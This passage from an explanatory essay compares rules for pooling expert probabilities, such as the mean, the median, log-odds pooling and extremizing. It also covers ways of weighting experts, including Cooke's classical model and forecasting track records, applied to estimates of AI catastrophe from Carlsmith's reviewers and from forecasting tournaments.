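The ten estimates of AI catastrophe produce much larger differences:

| Rule | All ten | Without Thorstad | Without Kokotajlo |
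|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.6% | 11.8% | 6.9% |
| Median | 4.3% | 5.1% | 3.5% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 1.4% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| Log-odds pool | 1.5% | 5.1% | 1.0% |

The geometric mean of probabilities is unsuitable for most purposes because its results for an event and its complement can add up to less than 100%. Here it gives 1.4% for catastrophe and 88.1% for no catastrophe, a total of 89.5%. Dividing each result by their sum fixes this and gives the log-odds pool.

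The mean depends mostly on the highest estimates. Kokotajlo and Lifland contribute 70% of it, and it would hardly change if everyone with an estimate below 1% had answered zero. The log-odds pool is very sensitive to the lowest estimate. Thorstad's total is small because he gave 0.1% to alignment difficulty and 0.5% to disempowerment. If he had given 1% and 5%, the mean would still be 10.6%, but the log-odds pool would rise from 1.5% to 2.4%. Few people have practice telling a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance, so the group answer's dependence on that distinction is a concern.

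### Shared and separate evidence

The right way to pool also depends on how much of the experts' evidence is the same, which can't be determined from their probabilities alone. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, illustrates this with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Two experts predicting tomorrow's flip each start at 50%, see one flip land heads and move to 2/3. The group's probability should also be 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 3/4 if they saw different flips, because the group then has more evidence than either expert. All four rules give 2/3 in both cases.

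Both experts in this example are calibrated, meaning that when they give an event a probability of 2/3, it happens two thirds of the time. But if they saw different flips, the pool is not calibrated, because heads comes up three quarters of the time when the pool gives it 2/3. *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) studies how to build a calibrated pool. Building one requires records of how each expert's forecasts vary from case to case.

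Suppose, to adapt one of their examples, that two doctors estimate the chance of a disease in three equally common types of patient:

| Patient type | First doctor | Second doctor | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| 3 | 70% | 60% | 70% |

The first doctor can't tell types 1 and 2 apart, so the 30% is an average over both. The second doctor's forecast shows that type 1 has a 10% risk, so type 2 must have a 50% risk. The correct answer is sometimes one doctor's number and sometimes between the two, so no fixed average of the two is always correct. Nobody has comparable records for forecasts of AI catastrophe.

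The right answer can even lie far outside the range of the forecasts. Suppose three players are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king. The first two look at their own cards, and each says there is a 50% chance that the third player has the king. Every rule above would combine these forecasts into 50%, but the third player must have the king, because either of the first two would have said 0% if they held it.

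If a compiler knows how the sources are related, there is often an exact formula. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, derive several. Suppose two people start from the same prior probability π, then see separate evidence that is independent given the outcome. If their final odds are o₁ and o₂, the combined odds are:

O = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π) / π

The combined probability depends on where the forecasters started. If two people started at 50% and both now say 80%, their odds of 4 to 1 multiply to 16 to 1, or 94%. If they started at 80%, neither has learned anything, and the formula correctly gives 80%.

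The mean is exact in a different situation, when the numbers are estimates under alternative assumptions and exactly one of the assumptions is true, as in Carlsmith's GPT-6 example. By the law of total probability, the overall chance is then the mean of the estimates, weighted by the probability of each assumption.

Carlsmith's reviewers don't fit either situation well. They all read the same report and knew many of the same public facts, so their evidence overlapped heavily. They disagree mostly about how to interpret that evidence.

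### Arguments for the log-odds pool

The main argument for the log-odds pool is that a very low probability can be informative. Suppose an outsider gives an event 10% and an insider with private information gives it 1 in 1,000. The mean is 5.05%, and the log-odds pool is 1.04%. If the insider instead says 1 in 10,000, the mean barely changes, to 5.005%, so it reflects little of what the insider knows. The log-odds pool falls to 0.33%.

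Log-odds are also a natural unit for evidence, because updating by Bayes' rule means adding a term for the strength of the evidence to the old log-odds. Neyman explains that if everyone started from the same prior, the log-odds pool is what a person would believe after seeing evidence of average strength. The pool's main limitation is that separate pieces of evidence should be added, not averaged.

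A more technical argument for the log-odds pool is that it gives the same result whether pooling comes before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose two experts give an event probabilities of 10% and 1%, then both see evidence that is five times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Pooling their log-odds gives 14.3% in either order. Taking the mean of their probabilities gives 22.5% if pooling comes first and 20.3% if updating comes first. Statisticians call this consistency external Bayesianity, and with equal weights the log-odds pool is the standard rule that has it.

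Supporters of the mean can reasonably reply that the expert who said 10% deserves more weight once the new evidence appears, because that expert thought the evidence was more likely than the other expert did. Under the 10% forecast, the relative chance of seeing the evidence was 0.10 × 5 + 0.90 = 1.40, and under the 1% forecast it was 1.04. If the compiler weights the updated forecasts in proportion to these values, their mean is 22.5%, the same as if the forecasts were averaged before updating. Consistency therefore favors the log-odds pool only if the weights stay fixed.

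### Arguments for the mean

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay by Alex Mennen, defends the mean. One of its arguments matters for any tree with more than two branches at a node. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C will happen, and three experts give these probabilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Expert 3 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
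| Mean | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Log-odds pool of each column | 32.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| Median of each column | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The means add up to 100%, but the log-odds pools add up to about 97% and the medians to 75%. A commenter on the essay replied that the compiler can rescale the results. Rescaling makes them add up to 100%, but then the probability of A depends on whether anyone asked about B and C separately. Pettigrew's example showed the same problem for geometric averaging of whole distributions.

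Mennen also points out that probabilities lie between 0 and 1, while log-odds have no limits. One unreliable person out of ten can therefore move the mean by at most ten percentage points, but can move the log-odds pool by any amount. An extreme probability also isn't always a sign of strong evidence. An expert who knows only that a coin looks fair would give a particular sequence of 20 flips a probability of about one in a million. If another expert gives the same sequence 10%, the second expert is making the more surprising claim.

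The mean is also attractive when the probability feeds into a decision, because expected costs and benefits are proportional to probability. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and would save $500 million if a disaster happens. One expert gives the disaster a 10% probability and another gives it 0.1%, and a government thinks each is equally likely to be right. The expected saving is $50 million using the first estimate and $0.5 million using the second, which averages $25.25 million. The mean probability, 5.05%, gives the same figure. The log-odds pool, at 1.04%, gives an expected saving of $5.2 million and would lead the government to reject the precaution.

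Changing the second expert's answer to one in a billion would barely affect the expected saving under the mean, but would reduce it to about $5,000 under the log-odds pool, even though the first expert still sees a one-in-ten chance of losing $500 million. This difference is a strong reason to use the mean if exactly one of the experts is right and nobody knows which. The reason is much weaker if each expert has part of the evidence, or if the government can find out more before deciding.

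For the ten reviewers, the choice of pooling method affects whether a precaution is worth taking if it costs between 1.5% and 10.6% of the loss it would prevent. At a cost of 3%, for example, the precaution is worth taking under the mean or the median but not under the log-odds pool.

### Arguments for the median

The median is useful when some of the answers may be mistakes. A commenter on Mennen's essay imagines ten people estimating the chance that a lottery ticket with random numbers wins. Nine say 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket well worth buying. The median is 1 in 100 million, and the log-odds pool is about 1 in 20 million.

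Another commenter uses the same numbers to make the opposite point. Ten people estimate their chance of catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine calculate how rare a random sequence of that length would be and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks up the sequence, finds that it appears in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10. Only the tenth person's estimate is worth using, because it takes this fact into account, but the median discards it.

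The median of the ten reviewers' estimates depends only on Tarsney's and Carlsmith's, as long as the others stay on the same side of those two. Thorstad could say 3% or one in a trillion without changing it. That makes the median a good choice when people have rounded or misread a question, but it also means that an extreme answer has no extra influence when there is a good reason for it.

### How the rules perform on real questions

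In a comparison on 856 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, the log-odds pool was the most accurate of the three main rules:

| Rule | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds pool | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Mean | 0.122 | 0.391 |

The Brier score here counts only the "yes" branch, so it is half what it would be with both branches. The log score applies the log loss from the curve-fitting example to real outcomes. It is the average of −ln(q), where *q* is the forecast probability of what happened, and lower is again better.

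These results come from pools that give more weight to recent forecasts. Without that weighting, the log-odds pool scored 0.130 on a similar set of questions, so using up-to-date forecasts mattered more than the choice of rule. The geometric mean of probabilities did slightly better than the log-odds pool in an early version of the comparison, probably because Metaculus users tended to overestimate the chance of "yes". That advantage disappeared in a repeat of the analysis with newer questions.

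In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues also found that the log-odds pool beat the mean and the median, using 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical questions. David Seaver found little difference between the mean and the log-odds pool in an older experiment, where groups of four answered trivia questions. But the individual probabilities in that experiment were between 5% and 95%, a range in which the two rules usually give similar answers.

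This evidence may not apply to an AI catastrophe by 2070, for several reasons. About 36% of the Metaculus questions resolved "yes", and most had dozens of forecasters. All of the questions also resolved within a few years, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes.

More importantly, the comparison grouped forecasts into whole percentages from 1% to 99%, so it didn't test the log-odds pool on an entry as low as one in five million. Applying the same 1% floor to the ten reviewers' estimates would raise three of them to 1%. The mean would rise only from 10.6% to 10.8%, but the log-odds pool would rise from 1.5% to 5.1%. The rule that performed best on Metaculus is therefore closer to a log-odds pool with a floor.

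The Brier score also barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If an event has a 0.1% chance, a forecast of 1% has an expected score only 0.00008 worse than a forecast of 0.1%. No realistic number of questions about rare disasters would reveal a difference that small. The log score is more sensitive, but testing forecasts of one in a thousand would still take thousands of questions.

### Extremizing

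If people have separate evidence, an average of their forecasts is too cautious, as in the example with different coin flips. Extremizing corrects for this by multiplying the pooled log-odds by a factor γ (gamma) above 1:

ln(P* / (1 − P*)) = γ × ln(P / (1 − P))

P* is the extremized probability. In the coin example, the pooled odds are 2 to 1 and the correct odds are 3 to 1, so the correct factor is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.58. If the experts had seen the same flip, the factor would be 1.

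In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give two explanations for why pooled forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. The first is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Someone who should say 98% can err upward by only 2 points but downward by much more, so random errors pull the mean toward the middle. This doesn't affect the median, and arguably doesn't affect the log-odds pool. The second is that sensible people give estimates closer to 50% because they know they are missing some of the evidence, but the group as a whole is missing less of it than any one person. This affects the mean, the median and the log-odds pool.

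Satopää's team found that extremizing improved accuracy in their tournament, with good results from a factor of about 2. However, they chose the factor after seeing the outcomes. Unless a group is perfectly calibrated, some factor would always have improved its past forecasts, but that same factor may not improve future ones.

Correcting a pooled forecast for underconfidence can easily go wrong, as Metaculus data show. By the platform's own measure, its forecasters were 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% in the period that followed. Multiplying the pooled log odds by 2.5 hardly changed the Brier score and made the log score worse, from 0.371 to 0.387. A factor of about 1.5 improved both scores, but it was chosen in hindsight. When an analyst repeatedly fitted the factor to the previous 100 questions and applied it to later ones, it made almost no difference over the most recent 200.

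Neyman and the computer scientist Tim Roughgarden found a way to choose a factor without fitting it to past results. Their factor is the one that does best in the worst case, when an adversary decides what evidence each expert sees. They assume, roughly, that each additional expert provides less new information than the one before. The best factor rises toward √3 (about 1.73) as the number of experts grows. On 899 Metaculus questions, this method improved the log-odds pool's Brier score from 0.116 to 0.111, matching the best factor chosen in hindsight.

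This is the best argument for extremizing, but the proof is about estimates of a quantity, such as next year's economic growth, so applying it to log-odds is a further assumption. The condition also fails in the card game, where the second player's forecast is more informative once you know the first player's, because the two together reveal who has the king.

For rare events, there is a more basic problem. The usual formula pushes every forecast away from 50%, which makes sense only if 50% was a reasonable starting point. Neyman recommends moving the pool away from the experts' prior. Write L for the pooled log-odds and B for the log-odds of the prior:

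L* = B + γ × (L − B)

On Metaculus, 36% of the questions resolved "yes", and using that share as the prior lowered the Brier score further, to 0.106. This too involved some hindsight, since the 36% came from the same questions.

For an AI catastrophe, nobody knows what prior to use, and the answer depends heavily on it. Here is what happens to the ten reviewers' log-odds pool of 1.5% with a factor of 1.73:

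| Prior | Extremized result |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.08% |
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 2.1% |
| 0.1% | 10.5% |

The reviewers' estimates would be evidence against catastrophe to someone who starts at 50%, but evidence for it to someone who starts at 0.1%. Extremizing strengthens the evidence in both cases, so the two results differ by a factor of more than 100, far more than the results of the four pooling rules. For this reason, and because the reviewers share so much of their evidence, a compiler should not extremize the reviewers' pooled estimate.

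### Choosing a rule

Tammet and colleagues suggest that anyone combining probabilities should first ask what the numbers represent and how the sources are related. The following guide adapts their results to forecast trees and adds the median, which they don't cover:

| Situation | What to do |
|---|---|
| The numbers are answers under alternative assumptions, and one assumption is true | Take the mean, weighted by the probability of each assumption |
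| People have the same evidence, and differ only in how they read it | Use the log-odds pool without extremizing |
| People have independent evidence and a known common prior | Multiply their odds and correct for the prior |
| Some of the evidence is shared | Use the log-odds pool, and extremize only if there is a track record and a defensible prior |
| Everyone overstates their log-odds by the same known factor | Divide the log-odds by that factor before combining them |
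| Some entries may be mistakes, or give only an upper limit | Use the median |
| The numbers are probabilities of different routes to disaster | Don't average them, and calculate the chance that at least one happens |

The last situation is easy to overlook because the numbers look the same on a spreadsheet. If two independent routes to disaster have probabilities of 30% and 80%, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 86%. If the less likely route can lead to disaster only when the other does, the chance is 80%. Averaging would give 55%, which is lower than the probability of the likelier route alone.

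Partly shared evidence is the most common situation and the hardest to handle. Tammet and colleagues simulated two sources that shared one observation and each had another of their own. The best single factor was 1.2, but it didn't give the right answer, because the correction needed varies with what each source saw.

They also measured how much accuracy a forecaster loses by choosing the wrong rule. They used a log score in bits, in which a loss of 0.089 per question would leave a bettor with about half as much money after ten bets as someone using the right rule:

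| Correct rule | Loss from the mean | Loss from the log-odds pool | Loss from multiplying odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Multiplying odds | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Log-odds pool | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

Multiplying odds is risky unless the evidence is independent. The log-odds pool is never the worst choice in these simulations and performs almost as well as the mean when the mean is the correct method, so it is a good default for ordinary questions. But the simulations involved only two sources, and those with independent evidence were between 55% and 95% reliable. Like the Metaculus data, the simulations offer little guidance on how to treat someone who gives an event a probability of one in five million.

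For Carlsmith's reviewers, the median of 4.3% is the safest summary of what the group thought. The log-odds pool gives a similar 5.1% if the compiler removes Thorstad's estimate or sets a floor of 1%, but someone could choose either adjustment to get a preferred result. The mean of 10.6% is a better input for a decision about precautions if the decision-maker thinks any of the ten could be right and doesn't know which. A compiler should pick the rule before calculating the answer and publish the individual estimates so that readers can apply a different rule.

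## Deciding how much each person's estimate counts

Giving everyone equal weight, as compilers usually do because it looks neutral, lets whoever recruited the experts decide much of the answer. Carlsmith's twelve reviewers put the overall probability at 16.8% on average, and the eighteen superforecasters who gave a plain number averaged 2.6%. The mean is 8.3% if each of these thirty people counts equally and 9.7% if each group does. If Good Judgment had hired 180 superforecasters with the same average view, nobody would have learned anything new about AI, but counting people equally would give 3.5%.

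Whoever combines the estimates can instead give more weight to people who know the subject, give coherent answers, do well on a test, have a good forecasting record or think independently of the others. Each criterion needs evidence that it predicts accuracy on the question at hand.

### Knowledge and coherence

Subject knowledge, the most obvious reason to give someone's estimate extra weight, is a weaker guide to forecasting ability than most people expect. IFP's *Can policymakers trust forecasters* cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 finding that regional specialists had little advantage in predicting events in their own region. Roger Cooke, who developed the best-known method for testing experts, writes in *Resources* magazine that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status.

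Knowledge does help with technical questions. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which Cooke and Goossens compared teachers at a technical training institution with their students. On technical items, the teachers gave narrower ranges and were better calibrated.

Carlsmith's premises call for several kinds of knowledge. A machine learning researcher may know most about timelines and alignment difficulty, and an economist about incentives. The last premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, is partly a question of value, so a philosopher might have more to say about it than either. If the weights are meant to reflect knowledge, it makes more sense to vary each person's weight from node to node than to use one weight for the whole tree.

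Coherence is easier to measure, because the compiler doesn't have to wait for events to happen. Someone who contradicts themselves may also have thought less carefully. A simple rule might halve a person's weight for every 0.01 of incoherence, measured by the squared distances calculated earlier. Kokotajlo, at 0.031, would keep 12% of his normal weight. The mean of the ten complete sets of answers from Carlsmith and his reviewers would fall from 10.6% to 7.4%.

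That would be a bad reason to lower the forecast. Kokotajlo's total differs from his product partly because he distrusts long chains of premises, whereas most of the people whose totals match their products exactly probably just multiplied their answers. Coherence weighting would also leave Superforecaster Expert #4 with 87% of the normal weight, even though that person's total is 700 times the product. Coherence weights make more sense when people have judged many related events separately and had no chance to calculate one answer from the others.

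### Cooke's classical model

Cooke's classical model tests experts instead of relying on their reputations. Besides the main questions, experts answer seed questions, whose answers the researchers already know or will soon learn. For example, in *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*, Colson, Megiddo and colleagues (2019) tested their experts on ten seed questions based on European surveillance data before asking them to forecast antibiotic resistance in four European countries up to 2026.

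The standard version works as follows:

1. For each seed question, the expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four bins, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.
2. The researchers calculate how well the expert's bins match those percentages. If *N* is the number of seed questions, *s* is the share of true values in a bin and *p* is the expected share, they add up the following over the four bins:

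   T = 2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

The calibration score is the probability, from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that a perfectly calibrated expert would rarely do so badly.
3. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. For each question, the researchers find the smallest range that covers the true value and everyone's answers, and extend it by 10% at each end. If *r* is the share of this range that a bin takes up, the score is Σ p ln(p / r), averaged over the questions. On a range from 0 to 100, percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15, while percentiles of 10, 50 and 90 score only 0.04.
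4. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off.
5. The researchers try different cut-offs and score each resulting pool as another expert. They keep the cut-off whose pool scores best on the seed questions, and use the resulting weights to average the experts' answers to the main questions.

Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions, and the best cut-off turns out to be 0.05. The information scores here are invented, and the calibration scores follow from the bins:

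| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values in each bin | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0, 5, 5, 0 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.002 | 0.55 |
| Information score | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.83 | 0.004 | 0.28 |
| Weight | 75% | 0% | 25% |

Expert B is overconfident, because the true value fell outside B's 90% ranges six times out of ten. Expert C's ranges always contained the true value but were so wide that they gave little information. If A, B and C then put the probability of an AI milestone at 60%, 90% and 30%, the weighted mean is 52.5%, compared with 60% under equal weights.

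Colson and colleagues explain that the cut-off also gives experts an incentive to say what they really believe, because doing so maximizes their expected weight in the long run. But no study of AI risk is likely to have enough seed questions for this long-run result to apply.

With so few seed questions, a little bad luck can take away most of an expert's weight. If two more of the ten true values had fallen outside Expert A's ranges, one above and one below, A's calibration score would have been 0.10 and A's weight would have been 27% instead of 75%. The calibration score is a p-value, so luck alone spreads the scores of perfectly calibrated experts roughly evenly between 0 and 1. If two such experts make independent errors, one will score at least twice as high as the other about half the time.

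Experts' scores can differ enormously. *A novel approach for evaluating contact patterns and risk mitigation strategies*, a study of COVID-19 in English primary schools, tested 27 teachers on seven seed questions and gave all of them some weight. One teacher's combined score was about 14 million times another's.

### Do tested weights beat equal weights?

There is a good case for testing experts. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke looked at 33 applications of the classical model between 2006 and March 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

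It is harder to show that the resulting weights improve the forecast. Cooke and Goossens compared performance weights, equal weights and the single best expert in 45 earlier studies. They scored each method by the product of calibration and information, which performance weights are designed to maximize, and used the same seed questions that had set the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* points out that both choices may have favored performance weights.

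Later tests dealt with the second problem by setting some seed questions aside. In 26 of 33 studies since 2006, performance weights based on 80% of the seed questions beat equal weights on the rest. If the two methods were equally accurate, a result this good would happen about once in a thousand times. The score was still the product of calibration and information.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) measured the accuracy of point predictions instead, using a larger set of answers from 530 experts to 580 seed questions. Averaging the experts' medians was the least accurate method. Averaging their whole distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result improved accuracy by 46%, and using performance weights raised that to 65%. So the weights helped, but most of the gain came from asking for distributions.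 A yes-or-no node can't get that gain, because averaging distributions over "yes" and "no" is the same as averaging the probabilities.

Critics also doubt that the tests can distinguish between experts. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's argument that ten seed questions are too few to establish whether someone is calibrated. Bolger and Rowe calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

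Ten seed questions may also contain less information than they appear to. The calibration score assumes that each question is a separate test, but researchers often ask about the same quantity in several regions or years, so one unexpected event can make a well-calibrated expert wrong on many questions. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) estimated that the 18 to 21 seed questions in three social science studies carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In simulations with strong dependence between questions, a test that should wrongly reject 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them.

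On balance, performance weights seem to give a modest improvement when there are many independent seed questions and those questions resemble the main ones. Forecasts of AI catastrophe meet neither condition very well.

### What could serve as seed questions for AI?

*World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, a study of foodborne disease, describes the ideal seed question as one whose answer nobody knows yet but the researchers expect to learn later. AI benchmarks fit this description well because new results appear every few months. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts with end-of-2025 results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The forecast for OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, was 60%, and the result was 72.6%.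 The median forecast for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, was about 20 percentage points too low.

For Carlsmith's argument, however, the seed questions become less relevant with each premise:

| Premise | Possible seed question | What it would leave untested |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | What will the best benchmark score be next year? | Whether good scores mean real-world ability |
| Incentives | How much will companies earn from AI agents next year? | Whether narrower systems could do the same work |
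| Alignment difficulty | How often will next year's models cheat on a particular test? | Whether today's safety methods will work on much more capable systems |
| High-impact failures | How much damage will next year's worst AI accident do? | Whether damage could reach $1 trillion |
| Disempowerment | Nothing close | Almost everything |
| Catastrophe | None, since this is partly a value judgment | Everything |

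This is an example of what *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) calls "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Someone's score on the first row would be weak evidence of how good their judgment is on the fifth.

Benchmark questions also share a cause, since one unusually good model can beat expectations on all of them. Calleo shows that this limits what a test can reveal, however long it is. If the correlation between any two surprises is at least ρ, the usual format cannot provide more information than 3.7 / ρ independent questions. At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred benchmark questions would provide no more information than about seven independent ones. A compiler should therefore mix benchmarks with questions about revenue, legislation, accidents and other things that do not all depend on the next model.

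### AI experts and superforecasters

Without seed questions, a compiler can look at how people's past forecasts turned out. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of various disasters. One question asked whether AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports medians of 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, barely moved either group.

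Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad:

| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
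| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress, but the superforecasters were further off. Bayes' rule can turn these numbers into weights. The compiler starts with equal weights and multiplies each group's weight by the probability it gave to each outcome. If the four outcomes are independent, the experts end up with 98.5% of the weight, and the combined estimate of AI catastrophe is 11.9%. But all four resulted from the same improvement in language models. If they amount to one surprise, a fairer calculation uses the geometric mean of the four ratios between the groups' probabilities. The experts then get 74% of the weight, and the combined estimate is 9.4%.

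Both calculations assume that people who are good at predicting AI progress are also good at predicting AI catastrophes, and the tournament provides no evidence for that. Across the 38 questions with answers, participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. Experts and superforecasters were also about equally accurate overall. Like the AI experts, the climate technology experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but progress in climate technology was slower than either group expected. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of green hydrogen was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. Specialists may simply tend to expect rapid change in their own field, which turned out to be right for AI.

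More recent AI forecasts show the same pattern. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (24 October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of them and concluded that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

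The experts' own record is far from perfect. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of such a breakthrough by December 2027 at 7%. But most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. The superforecasters' caution may therefore be more useful for questions about AI's effects on the world than about its capabilities.

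In a forecast tree, the records are a good reason to give AI experts more weight on timelines and to doubt any low estimate of catastrophe that depends on slow progress, but not to replace 2.13% with 12%. The two groups disagree about much more than timelines. After the tournament, participants also estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. The median rose from 0.225% to 1% among superforecasters and from 2% to 6% among experts, so the assumption narrowed the gap only from a factor of nine to a factor of six.

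Kokotajlo has an unusually long public record. In 2021 he wrote an essay about what 2026 would look like, which he evaluates in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He was also the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely quickly. According to the blog of the AI Futures Project, which he founded, real progress has been 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts.

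Giving Kokotajlo triple weight would raise the mean of the ten complete sets of answers from 10.6% to 16.1%. But timelines explain little of why his estimate is so high. His answers imply a 57% chance of catastrophe once APS systems are feasible, compared with about 8% for Carlsmith in 2021. His record of predicting AI progress doesn't show whether that 57% is accurate.

The tournament also scored participants on how well they predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, as a way to reward good forecasts of distant events. These scores could be mistaken for a record of accuracy. People who scored well tended to be less worried about AI. The best fifth of the AI experts, for example, had a median of 3% for AI catastrophe, though this was only five people. But the superforecasters did better mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar notes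 that they are a fairly small social group who have discussed forecasts with one another a lot, so a high score could reflect familiarity. A compiler who gives high scorers more weight may be favoring people who think alike.

### Weights that nobody chose

When people think alike, each additional person provides less new information. If every pair of experts has errors with a correlation of ρ, then *n* experts are worth only this many independent ones:

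n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between estimates were 0.3, the 33 people in the two tables would give about as much information as three independent estimates. Nobody knows the real correlation, but everyone in the tables was responding to the same report and six premises. Adding similar people hardly makes the mean more reliable, but it pulls the mean toward their shared view.

Recruitment has the same effect. For another study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people because they disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group predicted a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the skeptical group predicted 0.12%. The average of all 22 forecasts would depend almost entirely on how many people the organizers had invited from each side. That would be a flaw in a compiled forecast, but it wasn't one in the institute's study, which was looking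 for the causes of the disagreement.

The people who give estimates also select themselves. Those who publish a probability of doom without being asked probably find the question more important than those who don't. Compilers should therefore record how many people each survey invited and how many replied, and whether those who replied differ in any obvious way from the whole group invited.

The same person can appear in several sources. Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, so a compiler who uses both LEAP's results and Todd's published forecasts counts him twice. The persuasion tournament and Good Judgment's review of Carlsmith's report both used superforecasters in 2022, and some may have taken part in both. If the names are available, the compiler should keep only each person's most recent answer to each question. If they aren't, it is safer to treat the two studies as overlapping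 than as independent.

Copied estimates can be hard to spot, and they give their source extra weight. Suppose someone compiling estimates finds six published figures for a risk, four at 10% and two at 1%. The mean is 7%. If all four 10% figures came from the same survey, there are only three separate estimates, and their mean is 4%. Tracing each number to its origin can therefore matter more than choosing between elaborate weighting formulas.

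For Carlsmith's two tables, the most defensible approach is to weight people equally within each group and show the groups separately. A compiler who needs a single number can give the groups equal weight and also report the results when the reviewers get 25% and 75% of the weight. With the averages above, those results are 6.2% and 13.3%.

### Structured panels

Many of these problems arise because the compiler has to use answers given for other purposes. The alternative is to recruit a panel and ask everyone the same questions. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) did this in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, for a model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. They wanted to know how much AI would increase the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage.

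The study followed the IDEA protocol, which stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate:

1. Each expert studies the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. They also write down their reasons.
2. The experts see one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator. In this study, the facilitators were superforecasters.
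3. Each expert privately gives a second, final set of answers.
4. The researchers combine the final answers. Murray and colleagues fitted a curve to each expert's range and drew random samples from all the experts equally often, which amounts to a linear pool with equal weights.

The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings without forcing people to agree. It would have helped with Carlsmith's tables, where someone could have asked Superforecaster Expert #9 about the contradiction between 0.4% and 15%.

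A panel still has the selection problem. The researchers approached 43 experts and only nine took part, perhaps because the work was so demanding. The ransomware model alone required 50 estimates from each person, with ranges and reasons. Some answers were still odd. One expert gave a value that was a third of the estimate for a world without AI, apparently because they ignored that baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

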